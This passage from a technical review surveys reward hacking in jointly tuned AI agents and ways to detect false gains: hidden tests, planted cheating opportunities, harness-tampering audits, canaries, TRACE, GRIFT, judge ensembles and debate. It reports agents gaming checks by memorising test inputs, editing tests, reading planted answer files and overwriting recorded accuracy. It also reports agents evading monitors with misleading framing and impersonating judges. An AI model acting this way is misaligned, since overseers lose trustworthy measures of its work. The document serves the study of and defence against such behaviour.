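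The growth condition only partly carries over, because Moya and colleagues assume fixed prompts. It can describe a phase of weight training under one harness, but a new prompt can change both q and the leakage at once, with no change to the weights. In the simplest case above, a prompt that raised the share of wrong answers among accepted ones from 40% to 60% would make accepted errors grow relative to correct responses instead of shrinking. A prompt that lowered the share could stop their growth.

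A team using projected audit correction in a joint system would need to audit new responses after each prompt change, because an audit set collected under the old prompt may not include the errors that the new prompt produces. The correction also changes only the weights, so the prompt search would still choose prompts by the flawed score and could bring back an error that the correction had just removed.

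## What outside evidence exposes a false gain?

A false gain is a rise in the tuning evaluator's score without a real improvement in the work. The training record alone can't reveal one, so every detection method adds something from outside it. The most direct method adds a second judgement of the same outputs. Others add a list of forbidden actions, a case with a deliberately wrong answer, or an assumption about how a cheating model reasons.

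### Hidden tests of the same program

The visible tests in SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check those features in combination. The 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests, so a perfect score is possible.

The "compiler" that was really a table of memorised inputs scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search kept the table because it selected by visible score. Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but failed in combination. For example, one database passed every visible test but only 35%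 of the hidden ones.

The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates tended to grow with program size, though size is only a rough guide. Zhao and colleagues reported a worst-case gap of 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

A small gap doesn't prove that a program is correct, because hidden tests can miss faults too. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed a public suite of more than 900 programs but scored only 83.3% on SpecBench's hidden tests. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one with a "break" statement outside any loop. The public suite had not tested for this, but SpecBench's hidden tests included 61 invalid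 programs. A second suite modelled on the public one would probably have missed the fault. Whoever writes the independent tests should therefore work from the specification, not from the existing tests.

A gain can also be false without cheating. In an earlier experiment, the same group had agents speed up individual operations on graphics processors, then ran the new code inside complete training jobs. In 73.8% of cases, the operation ran faster when tested alone but the training job did not. Some of these operations may not have been the bottleneck.

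### Planted opportunities to cheat

Another approach is to give the agent a chance to cheat and record whether it does. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) requires the designer to define each hack in advance, along with an automatic rule for recognising it, so no judge has to interpret what the agent did. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied this idea to 89 command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put the reference solution and tests in a folder called "admin" in the agent's workspace, and a monitoring program logged every access to those files.

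The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent accessed the files, under increasingly specific instructions:

| | No warning | "Avoid hacking" | "Avoid the information leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read admin/" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
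| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

(The column headings paraphrase the instructions.)

Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because a developer can forbid cheating in general but doesn't know every loophole. The first column is harder to interpret because a note in the folder described the files but did not forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

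The log reliably records access to the folder, but it can't show whether the access was deliberate, because a command that searches every file in the workspace would probably trigger it too. The log also misses any exploit that doesn't touch the folder, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds on all reward hacking.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, instead made the tests contradict the task. If the specification requires a function to return 4, for example, the altered test might check for 5. They told agents to follow the specification, so a pass means the agent broke the instructions, for instance by editing the test or writing a special case for it. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter programming problems with one wrong value, it passed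 2.9%.

On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The choice of prompt did not significantly change scores on the original problems. A prompt search that uses only ordinary scores would therefore not favor the strict wording, and joint tuning could remove this protection by accident.

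Zhong and colleagues also had language models read the transcripts and look for cheating. These monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Some agents got past them by presenting the forbidden behavior as "backward compatibility".

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the type of opportunity. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on other benchmarks and found that the models cheated on 78–100% of ImpossibleBench tasks but on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking. Among the four, GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

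These benchmarks measure a tendency to cheat, so they can't by themselves show that a particular gain is false. They are most useful for comparing a system before and after tuning. If the system cheats more often on the same planted tasks after tuning, the team has a reason to examine the system's successes on ordinary tasks more closely.

### Audits of harness changes

Joint tuning leaves a record of every edit to the harness, which an auditor can inspect. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example of a long, mostly harmless change containing two lines that overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

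They classify each harmful edit by where it acts and which obligation it breaks. An edit can act on execution, evaluation, selection, recording, or propagation, which means passing material to later rounds. The seven obligations are below, with an invented violation of each:

| Obligation | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| The measurement supports the claim made from it | Timing a program after it has cached the answers |
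| Records match what happened | Saving 1.0 as the accuracy when it was 0.6 |
| The required procedure is followed | Skipping the second of two required test runs |
| Access stays within its limits | Reading the held-out answers |
| Protected files stay intact | Rewriting a test file |
| Results have the right source | Crediting a new version with an old version's score |
| Nothing required is missing | Dropping the failed tasks before averaging |

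The two-line edit breaks the second obligation, and it acts on recording.

No verified labels exist for real harness changes, so Wang and colleagues created some. They had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into changes recorded from three real systems. Both edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. This pairing makes it harder for an auditor to succeed just by recognising GPT-5.6 Sol's writing style.

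In one test, the auditor judged a specified edit. In the other, it had to find the tampering within the whole change:

| Auditor | Specified edits judged correctly (%) | Tampering edits found (%) | Benign edits wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.6 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 84.2 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 86.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6 | 74.9 | 6.3 |
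| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0 | 24.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5 | 83.4 | 81.2 |

The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering only because it flagged nearly everything. Even the best auditors named the correct obligation for only about 50 to 60% of the tampering edits.

Wang and colleagues then used GPT-5.6 Luna, which is much cheaper to run than Sol, to audit published runs of five systems. Four of them rewrite agent code or workflows, and Luna flagged tampering in 18.3% of iterations for AFlow, 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 73.6% for HyperAgents and 84.6% for ADAS. It flagged tampering in 29.6% of iterations for ScientistOne, a research system that edits its workspace but not its own harness.

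One model flagged these cases, which are unconfirmed and probably include many false alarms. If a clean change contains ten edits as hard to judge as the benign ones in the test, and the auditor's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%. The definition of tampering also doesn't depend on intent or on any effect on the score, so an ordinary programming mistake can count.

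The audit's record of when the flagged edits appeared is more useful. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some flagged edits from the first ten iterations remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 flagged edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A team should therefore audit each change when the system makes it, before later changes build on it.

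If the evaluator is truly fixed, the harness should have no access to the code that produces the official score. If an edit reaches this code, the separation has failed, even if the score did not change. But an audit that finds no such edits does not show whether the weights contain exploits.

### Canaries

A canary is a test case whose expected answer an agent should not reach by ordinary reasoning. Wahi discovered the value of canaries by accident in a set of 47 contract-review cases. Because of an authoring mistake, one case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal legal violation. Several early runs still scored 47 out of 47, because the agents had found files from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. Without file access, the same system scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%).

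A passed canary is good evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause. According to Wahi, the cause could be leaked answers, coincidence, an ambiguous case or a fault in the evaluator. For example, a lenient judge might accept the agent's sensible answer even though it doesn't match the marked one. The team still has to read the run to find out what happened.

Failing the canary proves much less than passing it. An agent that copies answers only for cases that are hard for it might not copy this one, and a model that exploits a judge's bias towards long explanations may never look for an answer file. Canaries are therefore better for detecting leaked answers than for detecting a weak judge.

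Wahi recommends reporting canaries separately from ordinary accuracy, since counting them as part of it would reward wrong answers. Tuning should not use canary results either, because that would reward the optimiser for finding the leak the canaries are meant to reveal.

### Measuring how early a model can answer

Some detectors examine how the model reached its answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that cheating usually takes less reasoning than solving the problem. Their test, TRACE, has four steps:

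1. Take a response that earned the reward and cut its written reasoning at several points.
2. At each cut, make the model answer immediately. In mathematics they sample five answers.
3. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning the model was allowed to use, and measure the area under the curve.
4. Flag the response if this area is larger than the starting model's average.

Suppose the cuts are at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the reasoning. A model that copies a hint might earn average rewards of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, while one that solves the problem might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. The averages, which approximate the areas, are 0.92 and 0.32. If the starting model's average is 0.4, TRACE flags only the response from the model that copies the hint.

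Wang and colleagues tested TRACE on small Qwen models trained with deliberate loopholes. In one loophole, the problem's identification number was the correct answer. To label the hacks, they replaced that identification number with a wrong number and checked whether the model's answer became wrong too. They report F1, a score that combines the share of hacks found with the share of flags that are correct, where 1 is perfect. In mathematics, TRACE reached nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In a coding version, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored less than 0.1.

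TRACE assumes that the exploit is easier than the task and that the starting model doesn't already cheat. It works poorly on tasks that need little reasoning, including many multiple-choice questions, where even a model that isn't cheating may reach its answer early. It would also miss an exploit that takes as much work as the real solution.

Joint tuning makes the threshold harder to set. A good new prompt can help a model reach honest answers sooner, which raises its TRACE score even if the model isn't cheating. Setting the threshold from the starting weights' score under the new prompt would correct for this, but if the prompt contains an exploit, the model may cheat even with its starting weights, making the threshold too high. Wang and colleagues suggest calibrating on questions known to have no loopholes, which would also help here.

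### Gradient fingerprints

A gradient fingerprint describes how a model's weights would have to change to make one of its responses more likely. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, expect hacks and honest solutions to have different fingerprints. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

1. Add small trainable adapters to five layers of the model and calculate the gradient for each response.
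2. Compress each gradient into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint.
3. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
4. Inspect the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacks.
5. Score every other response by how close it is to each centre.

In the experiments, a strong language model did the inspection in step 4 without being told what the loophole was. On coding problems, GRIFT's F1 was about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a monitor that read the reasoning. On multiple-choice logic questions, the scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, in the same order. The logic result is weaker evidence because GPT-5 supplied the labels that counted as correct.

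The fingerprints also helped choose training data. Wang and colleagues started with a partly trained model that solved 30.5% of mathematics problems without using the hint. Training it further on responses that GRIFT classified as honest raised this to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for correct responses selected at random. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the loophole left in place and no filter, ended at 5.7%.

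GRIFT relies on hacking being the main difference between its two clusters, and on an inspector being able to recognise it from a few examples. It produces two clusters even if every response is honest. It became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering tends to produce clusters of similar size. In a jointly tuned system, the clusters might separate responses by prompt instead of by honesty, so a team should compare responses produced under the same prompt.

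Both detectors need access to the model, and researchers have tested them mainly on small models with planted loopholes. Neither would help with the earlier dispute about sorting "de Vries", because both programs are honest attempts and which one is wrong depends only on what the client wants. The detectors are better used to choose responses for review than to decide whether a gain is real.

### An evaluation plan for one system

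Suppose a team has a coding agent and 1,000 reports of software faults. It wants to tune the harness and weights together, using the projects' existing tests as evaluator A. Before tuning, it divides the reports so that no project appears in more than one set:

| Set | Reports | Use | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 600 | Train the weights and propose harness changes | A |
| Selection | 150 | Choose among the resulting versions | A |
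| Final | 250 | Compare the original and chosen pairs once | A and B |

The final set stays untouched until the team has frozen the chosen prompt and weights. This set needs to be fairly large. Most of Wahi's held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so one case could change the score by 12 to 25 points.

Evaluator B consists of new tests written by engineers who have read the fault reports but not A's tests. The engineers include tests for invalid inputs and any speed or security requirements, and they check that each project's accepted repair passes. B stays on a separate machine, and its results never reach the optimisers or the people choosing between versions.

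During tuning, a language model reviews every harness change and a person checks the changes it flags. The team also runs each saved version on a few tasks with contradictory tests or a monitored solution file. The team has to keep these results out of the tuning score, because training would otherwise reward the cheating that the tasks are meant to detect. The team investigates suspicious results, but they don't by themselves prove that a gain is false.

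The team also decides in advance what would count as a false gain. Here, A's score must clearly rise while B's results rule out an improvement of 8 points, the smallest that would justify the cost of tuning. Both evaluators then grade the same patches from the original and tuned pairs, with these invented results:

| | Original pair passes | Tuned pair passes | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
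| Evaluator A | 100 of 250 | 150 of 250 | +20.0 | +13.7 to +26.3 |
| Evaluator B | 90 of 250 | 93 of 250 | +1.2 | −4.2 to +6.6 |

Because both pairs attempt the same n tasks, the intervals depend on how many tasks change result. If b tasks go from fail to pass and c from pass to fail, the standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For evaluator B, 25 tasks improved and 22 got worse, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points. The interval extends about twice that far on either side of the change.

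By the team's rule, this is a false gain, because A's score has clearly risen and the whole interval for B is below 8 points. If B's interval had run from +2 to +14, the result would be undecided and the team would need more tasks. If the interval had been entirely above 8, the gain would count as real, though the team would still need a swap test to check whether it holds with a different harness or model.

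At least 57 of the tuned pair's patches passed A but failed B. Engineers should review these mixed with similar patches from the original pair, without knowing which system wrote each one. Some of B's tests may be wrong, as with the extra tests in Zhang's study. If so, the team would have to correct them and regrade both pairs. The engineers should also read a random sample of patches that passed both evaluators, since A and B may miss the same faults. TRACE or GRIFT could help find more patches to read, but only the random sample can show how common a problem is.

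The intervals account for variation between tasks but not between tuning runs, so a claim about the tuning method would require several runs. If the team uses the final results to improve the agent, those 250 reports become part of its development, and the next version needs a new final set.

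## Does it help to use better, more or changing evaluators?

A better evaluator usually helps, and several evaluators help if they make different mistakes. Changing the evaluator during training can close loopholes as they appear, but retraining it on the model's outputs can reinforce the evaluator's errors. Nearly all the evidence comes from systems that tune only the weights or only a prompt, so we can only infer that it applies to joint tuning.

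### Repairing a single judge

Rewording a judge's instructions may do little to make it more accurate. Wahi had a judge rate 54 code repositories from 1 to 5, compared its ratings with reference scores, and changed its prompt five times:

| Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
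| Score caps for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| Extra reasoning steps for verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| Score caps for subscriptions left open | 23 | 0.72 |
| Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi's explanation is that a judge can underweight or ignore a rubric's wording. In one case, the judge praised code as "defensive" and rated it 4, even though the code silently discarded every error. The judge had noticed the code but misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully wouldn't have helped. The last change kept the same rubric and only made the judge write its reasons before its score, because a judge that scores first tends to justify that score afterward.

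The evidence for this fix is weak, because Wahi ran each version once and the best prompt beat the original by only three repositories. The reference scores are also less reliable than they look, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories and a model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39. The final prompt matched 12 of the 15 human scores, which implies only 16 matches among the other 39. The prompt may have overfitted to the 15 repositories used for calibration, or it may agree less with the model that scored the rest.

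A judge that agrees better with reference scores may still be a worse source of reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that answer immediately with judges that reason first. Models usually improved more when trained against the judges that answered immediately, as measured by a separate "gold" evaluator. One suggested explanation is that reasoning judges learn arguments that fit their training examples but become unreliable as the model's outputs change. However, the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause.

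*EvoRS* (2026) concludes that developers should check an evaluator on the current model's outputs, not only on a fixed set. In joint tuning, they would need to repeat this check after changing either the prompt or the weights.

### Which errors do the most damage

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model has to explain each decision by naming the features behind it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. An explanation earns a high true reward if it names the features that matter and no others.

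They trained a four-billion-parameter model against flawed versions of this verifier. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, which is how often it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations (a tie counts as half). The true reward started at 0.73. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs:

| What the verifier does | Selection error | True reward after training |
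|---|---|---|
| Computes the exact reward | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Checks that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks that no important feature is missing | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Confuses a few related features | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 |

The verifier in the third row can't detect padding, so the model learned to name about eight features when three were enough. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every attempt full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. A language model judge did no measurable harm in its one run. Its scores were inaccurate, but it mostly ranked the explanations correctly.

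In the original experiments, the loss of true reward roughly followed a simple formula:

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of training steps with a usable signal

The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which overrate explanations on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and a usable signal in 60% of steps, the loss would be 0.22 with an optimistic verifier and 0.09 with a pessimistic one. Arunkumar and colleagues think the difference arises because a pessimistic verifier mostly wastes good attempts, while an optimistic one rewards an easy behavior that the model can learn to repeat.

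The size of the effect did not replicate. In ten runs with other models and settings, the verifier that missed padding always lowered the true reward, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference and confirmed none. Their advice to audit a verifier before training, and to prefer one that is too strict over one that is too lenient, relies only on the direction of the effect, but the evidence for it still comes from one narrow task.

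### Why judges with shared errors add little

A team can combine several judges by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when they disagree. Here is an invented example with three judges and two answers:

| | Judge scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Plain answer | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

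Averaging picks the padded answer because two judges overrate it, while the other two rules pick the plain one. If the third judge also overrated the padded answer, all three rules would pick it.

Coste and colleagues (2024) reported that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles do not eliminate it, because their members share some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before being fine-tuned into reward models.

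Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much shared errors matter. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The first term shrinks as the team adds judges, but the second approaches ρ. If each judge is typically off by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the typical error of the average is:

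| Number of judges | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Largely shared errors (ρ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 8.4 |

When judges largely share the same errors, going from four judges to 100 improves the average by less than half a point. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four real judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

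Optimisation makes the remaining error worse because it selects for outputs that the judges overrate. If a system picks the highest-scoring of K outputs, and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the expected overstatement is at most √(2V ln K), where V is the variance of the average error. For the best of 32 outputs, this limit is 26 points with one judge. Four judges lower it to 13 points if their errors are unrelated, but only to 23 if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.7.

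Disagreement between the judges can't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such an error requires outside evidence or extra assumptions. Moya and colleagues proved a similar result for a single verifier.

They also compared ways of combining five judges on 120 mathematics problems, using 32 answers per problem from a small model. For 44 of the problems, at least one answer was right. Averaging the judges' scores picked a right answer for 12 of these problems, taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement each did so for 13, and using the single best judge did so for 9. These differences are too small to rank the methods. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges picked a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

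For joint tuning, evaluators that work differently, such as a test suite and a language model, are probably more useful than several similar language models. But a team that uses all its evaluators in the tuning score has none left for an independent final check.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can't respond to a loophole that appears halfway through training. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, propose Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), in which a second language model keeps revising the judge's rubric. In their essay-writing experiment, this happened after every ten batches of training:

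1. The second model reads the task, a sample of recent essays, their scores and the current rubric. It looks for scoring mistakes and signs of reward hacking.
2. For each sampled essay, it proposes a revised rubric, with new criteria, examples or score ranges.
3. It merges these proposals into one rubric, which the judge uses from then on.

The table shows how the trained models did in head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4o, which had no part in this training. Higher ratings are better, and only ratings in the same row are comparable.

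| | MPO | Fixed initial rubric | Fixed expert rubric | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 32 billion parameters | 1168 | 984 | 1084 | 794 |
| Judge with 72 billion parameters | 1244 | 1111 | 706 | 889 |

With the expert rubric and the larger judge, the model learned to write only a title, which often scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeat runs also failed. The same rubric worked well with the smaller judge, so a larger judge is not always harder to exploit.

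Models trained with MPO also cheated sometimes, for instance by writing only a title or answering in Chinese, but later revisions of the rubric stopped this. MPO therefore corrected hacking after it started rather than preventing it. Results on other tasks were less clear. In mathematics, MPO reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 49.3% for the better of two fixed rubrics, a difference that could be due to chance. For summaries, GPT-4o preferred a model trained with a fixed rubric, though GPT-4o had helped refine that rubric.

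A changing rubric also makes scores from different stages hard to compare. In these experiments, the same essays scored lower under the later, stricter rubrics. A system like WHALE, which keeps the harness with the best score so far, could therefore keep an old harness only because it was scored under an easier rubric. To prevent this, the system would have to rescore the old and new harnesses under the current rubric.

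### When retraining the evaluator backfires

If the evaluator is a learned reward model, developers can retrain it on new judgements of the tuned model's outputs. This should correct the errors that the tuned model exploits, but *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that it can also make them worse. Ordinary training treats the current reward model as fixed and ignores how the tuned model's outputs will change the next one. The tuned model exploits an error, its poor outputs then dominate the retraining data, and the retrained reward model can still have the same error.

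Their remedy is to correct each output's score for its effect on retraining. In the simplest version, the corrected score is

r − γ(r − U)G

Here r is the reward model's score, U is the output's true value, and G measures how easily retraining on that output would shift its score. γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ is 0.5 and G is 2. The correction lowers the score of an output with a true value of 0.4 from 0.9 to 0.4. An output correctly scored at 0.7 keeps its score and now ranks above the first.

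Nobody knows U in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues estimate the correction from two successive versions of the reward model. If retraining lowered an output's score, the output was probably overrated. This assumes the new judgements used for retraining are right. If the people or models providing them also overrate the output, retraining won't lower its score and the method won't correct it.

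In a small simulation, standard training approached the best behavior and then drifted away, while the corrected version stayed there. Drift was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, and a larger reward model helped considerably.

They also tested the method on a language model with one billion parameters, using another model's preferences in place of human ones. On 817 questions, a separate judge preferred the version that estimated the correction over standard training by 242 to 201, with 374 ties. A version that used the true preferences, which would not normally be available, won by 440 to 256. These results suggest that the correction helps, though the practical gain is small.

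Another way to limit the feedback loop is to filter the retraining data. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that retrains its reward model only on judgements consistent with the final outcome. This ties the evaluator to actual outcomes, but requires a reliable way to check them.

### Random and private tests

Keeping the tests secret can encourage a developer to prepare for more than the tests cover. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter and a developer who may know others. The developer has no reason to work on anything else if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks. But if the evaluator draws a task at random and in private, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might come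 up, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

Secrecy wears off as the developer sees which tasks appear. Suppose the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter and has since seen n test tasks, out of N tasks that matter. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss from the developer's specialisation is at most

4B × n/(n + N)

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the formula is informative only while n is below a third of N. Drawing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes each round's score noisier. In their simulation of 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator always drew from the same limited set. It peaked and then shrank if the evaluator kept adding missing kinds of task, which in practice could come from incident reports or audits.

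These results concern developers who can reason about what a test might contain, so they don't directly apply to an optimiser. Reinforcement learning responds only to the rewards it receives. If the evaluator picks one of three checks at random for each output, a hack that passes two of them earns two-thirds of the full reward on average, the same as if the evaluator ran all three and averaged the results. A property that no check covers still earns nothing. Keeping the checks private may matter more for prompt search, where the prompt writer often reads the evaluator's feedback and could write the prompt to fit it.

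### Training with a critic

In debate training, a second player tries to show the judge what is wrong with an answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics. One model played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued against it. A weaker judge read both and decided whether the final answer was right. The judge voted eight times, and each player's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

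Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers.

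Slower learning could explain part of the delay in hacking, because debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning is a weaker explanation for the higher peak.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. They think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome without such limits. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. In an experiment by other researchers, cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate training raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge.

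The prompt had little influence on the trained critic. One version told it to confirm correct solutions and another told it to attack every solution, but both critics ended up equally adversarial because both received more reward when the solver lost. In a jointly tuned system, prompting for honesty may also have little effect if the weights are trained on a reward that favors something else.

### Learning to please any grader

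The main objection to using many evaluators is that the variety could teach a model to work out what each one rewards and produce it. A trick that exploits one evaluator is less useful when there are several, but a general habit of tailoring output to the evaluator works with all of them.

Suppose an invented trick adds 0.5 to the score from one judge, while studying the judge's apparent preferences adds 0.2 with any judge. The trick adds more if that one judge grades everything. But if five judges each grade a fifth of the outputs, the trick adds only 0.1 on average, while studying the judge's apparent preferences still adds 0.2.

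Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this argument in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their mathematical framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Genuine skill can also work across environments, so variety may strengthen both. The prediction is about varied training environments, so applying it to several evaluators of the same task is an extrapolation.

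*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a way to measure this habit. Suppose a model starts using a certain coding style after learning that its grader likes it. The model may be trying to please the grader, or it may assume that the user likes the style too. To tell which, the researchers fine-tune the model on synthetic documents that describe the grader as wanting one thing and the users or developers as wanting another, then observe which preference the model follows.

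They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking. But the experiment did not compare training with one grader to training with several, so it can't show that the variety of graders caused the increase.

Reward-seeking is a greater risk in joint tuning if the harness identifies the evaluator in use, because tuning can then train the model to behave differently for each evaluator. A team could remove this information from the harness. The team could also give the original and tuned pairs the same tasks with different descriptions of the grader, and check whether tuning has made the answers depend more on the description.

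## Does limiting the optimiser help?

Limits on the optimiser can reduce reward hacking, but they can't help it distinguish good high-scoring outputs from bad ones. A developer can limit how much the system's behavior changes, how long the search runs, or what information the search receives. Each limit can also hold back real improvement, and none is complete when the prompt and the weights change together.

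### KL penalties and extreme scores

A KL penalty, which lowers the reward by β times the KL divergence, can limit how much an evaluator's errors add to the score if those errors are bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t.

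Suppose a useless output has a reward of 1,000 and a starting probability of one in a billion. If training makes it appear once in every thousand responses, the average reward rises by about 1 and the divergence is only about 0.013. Now suppose another useless output has a reward of a million and a starting probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Making it appear once in a million responses also adds about 1, with a divergence of about 0.00003. With heavy tails, there are always more extreme outputs like these, so any given gain in reward is possible with as little divergence as you like. With light tails, the two starting probabilities might instead be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and each change would have a divergence of about 1.

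The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. But they doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward, and think this dependence may explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall.

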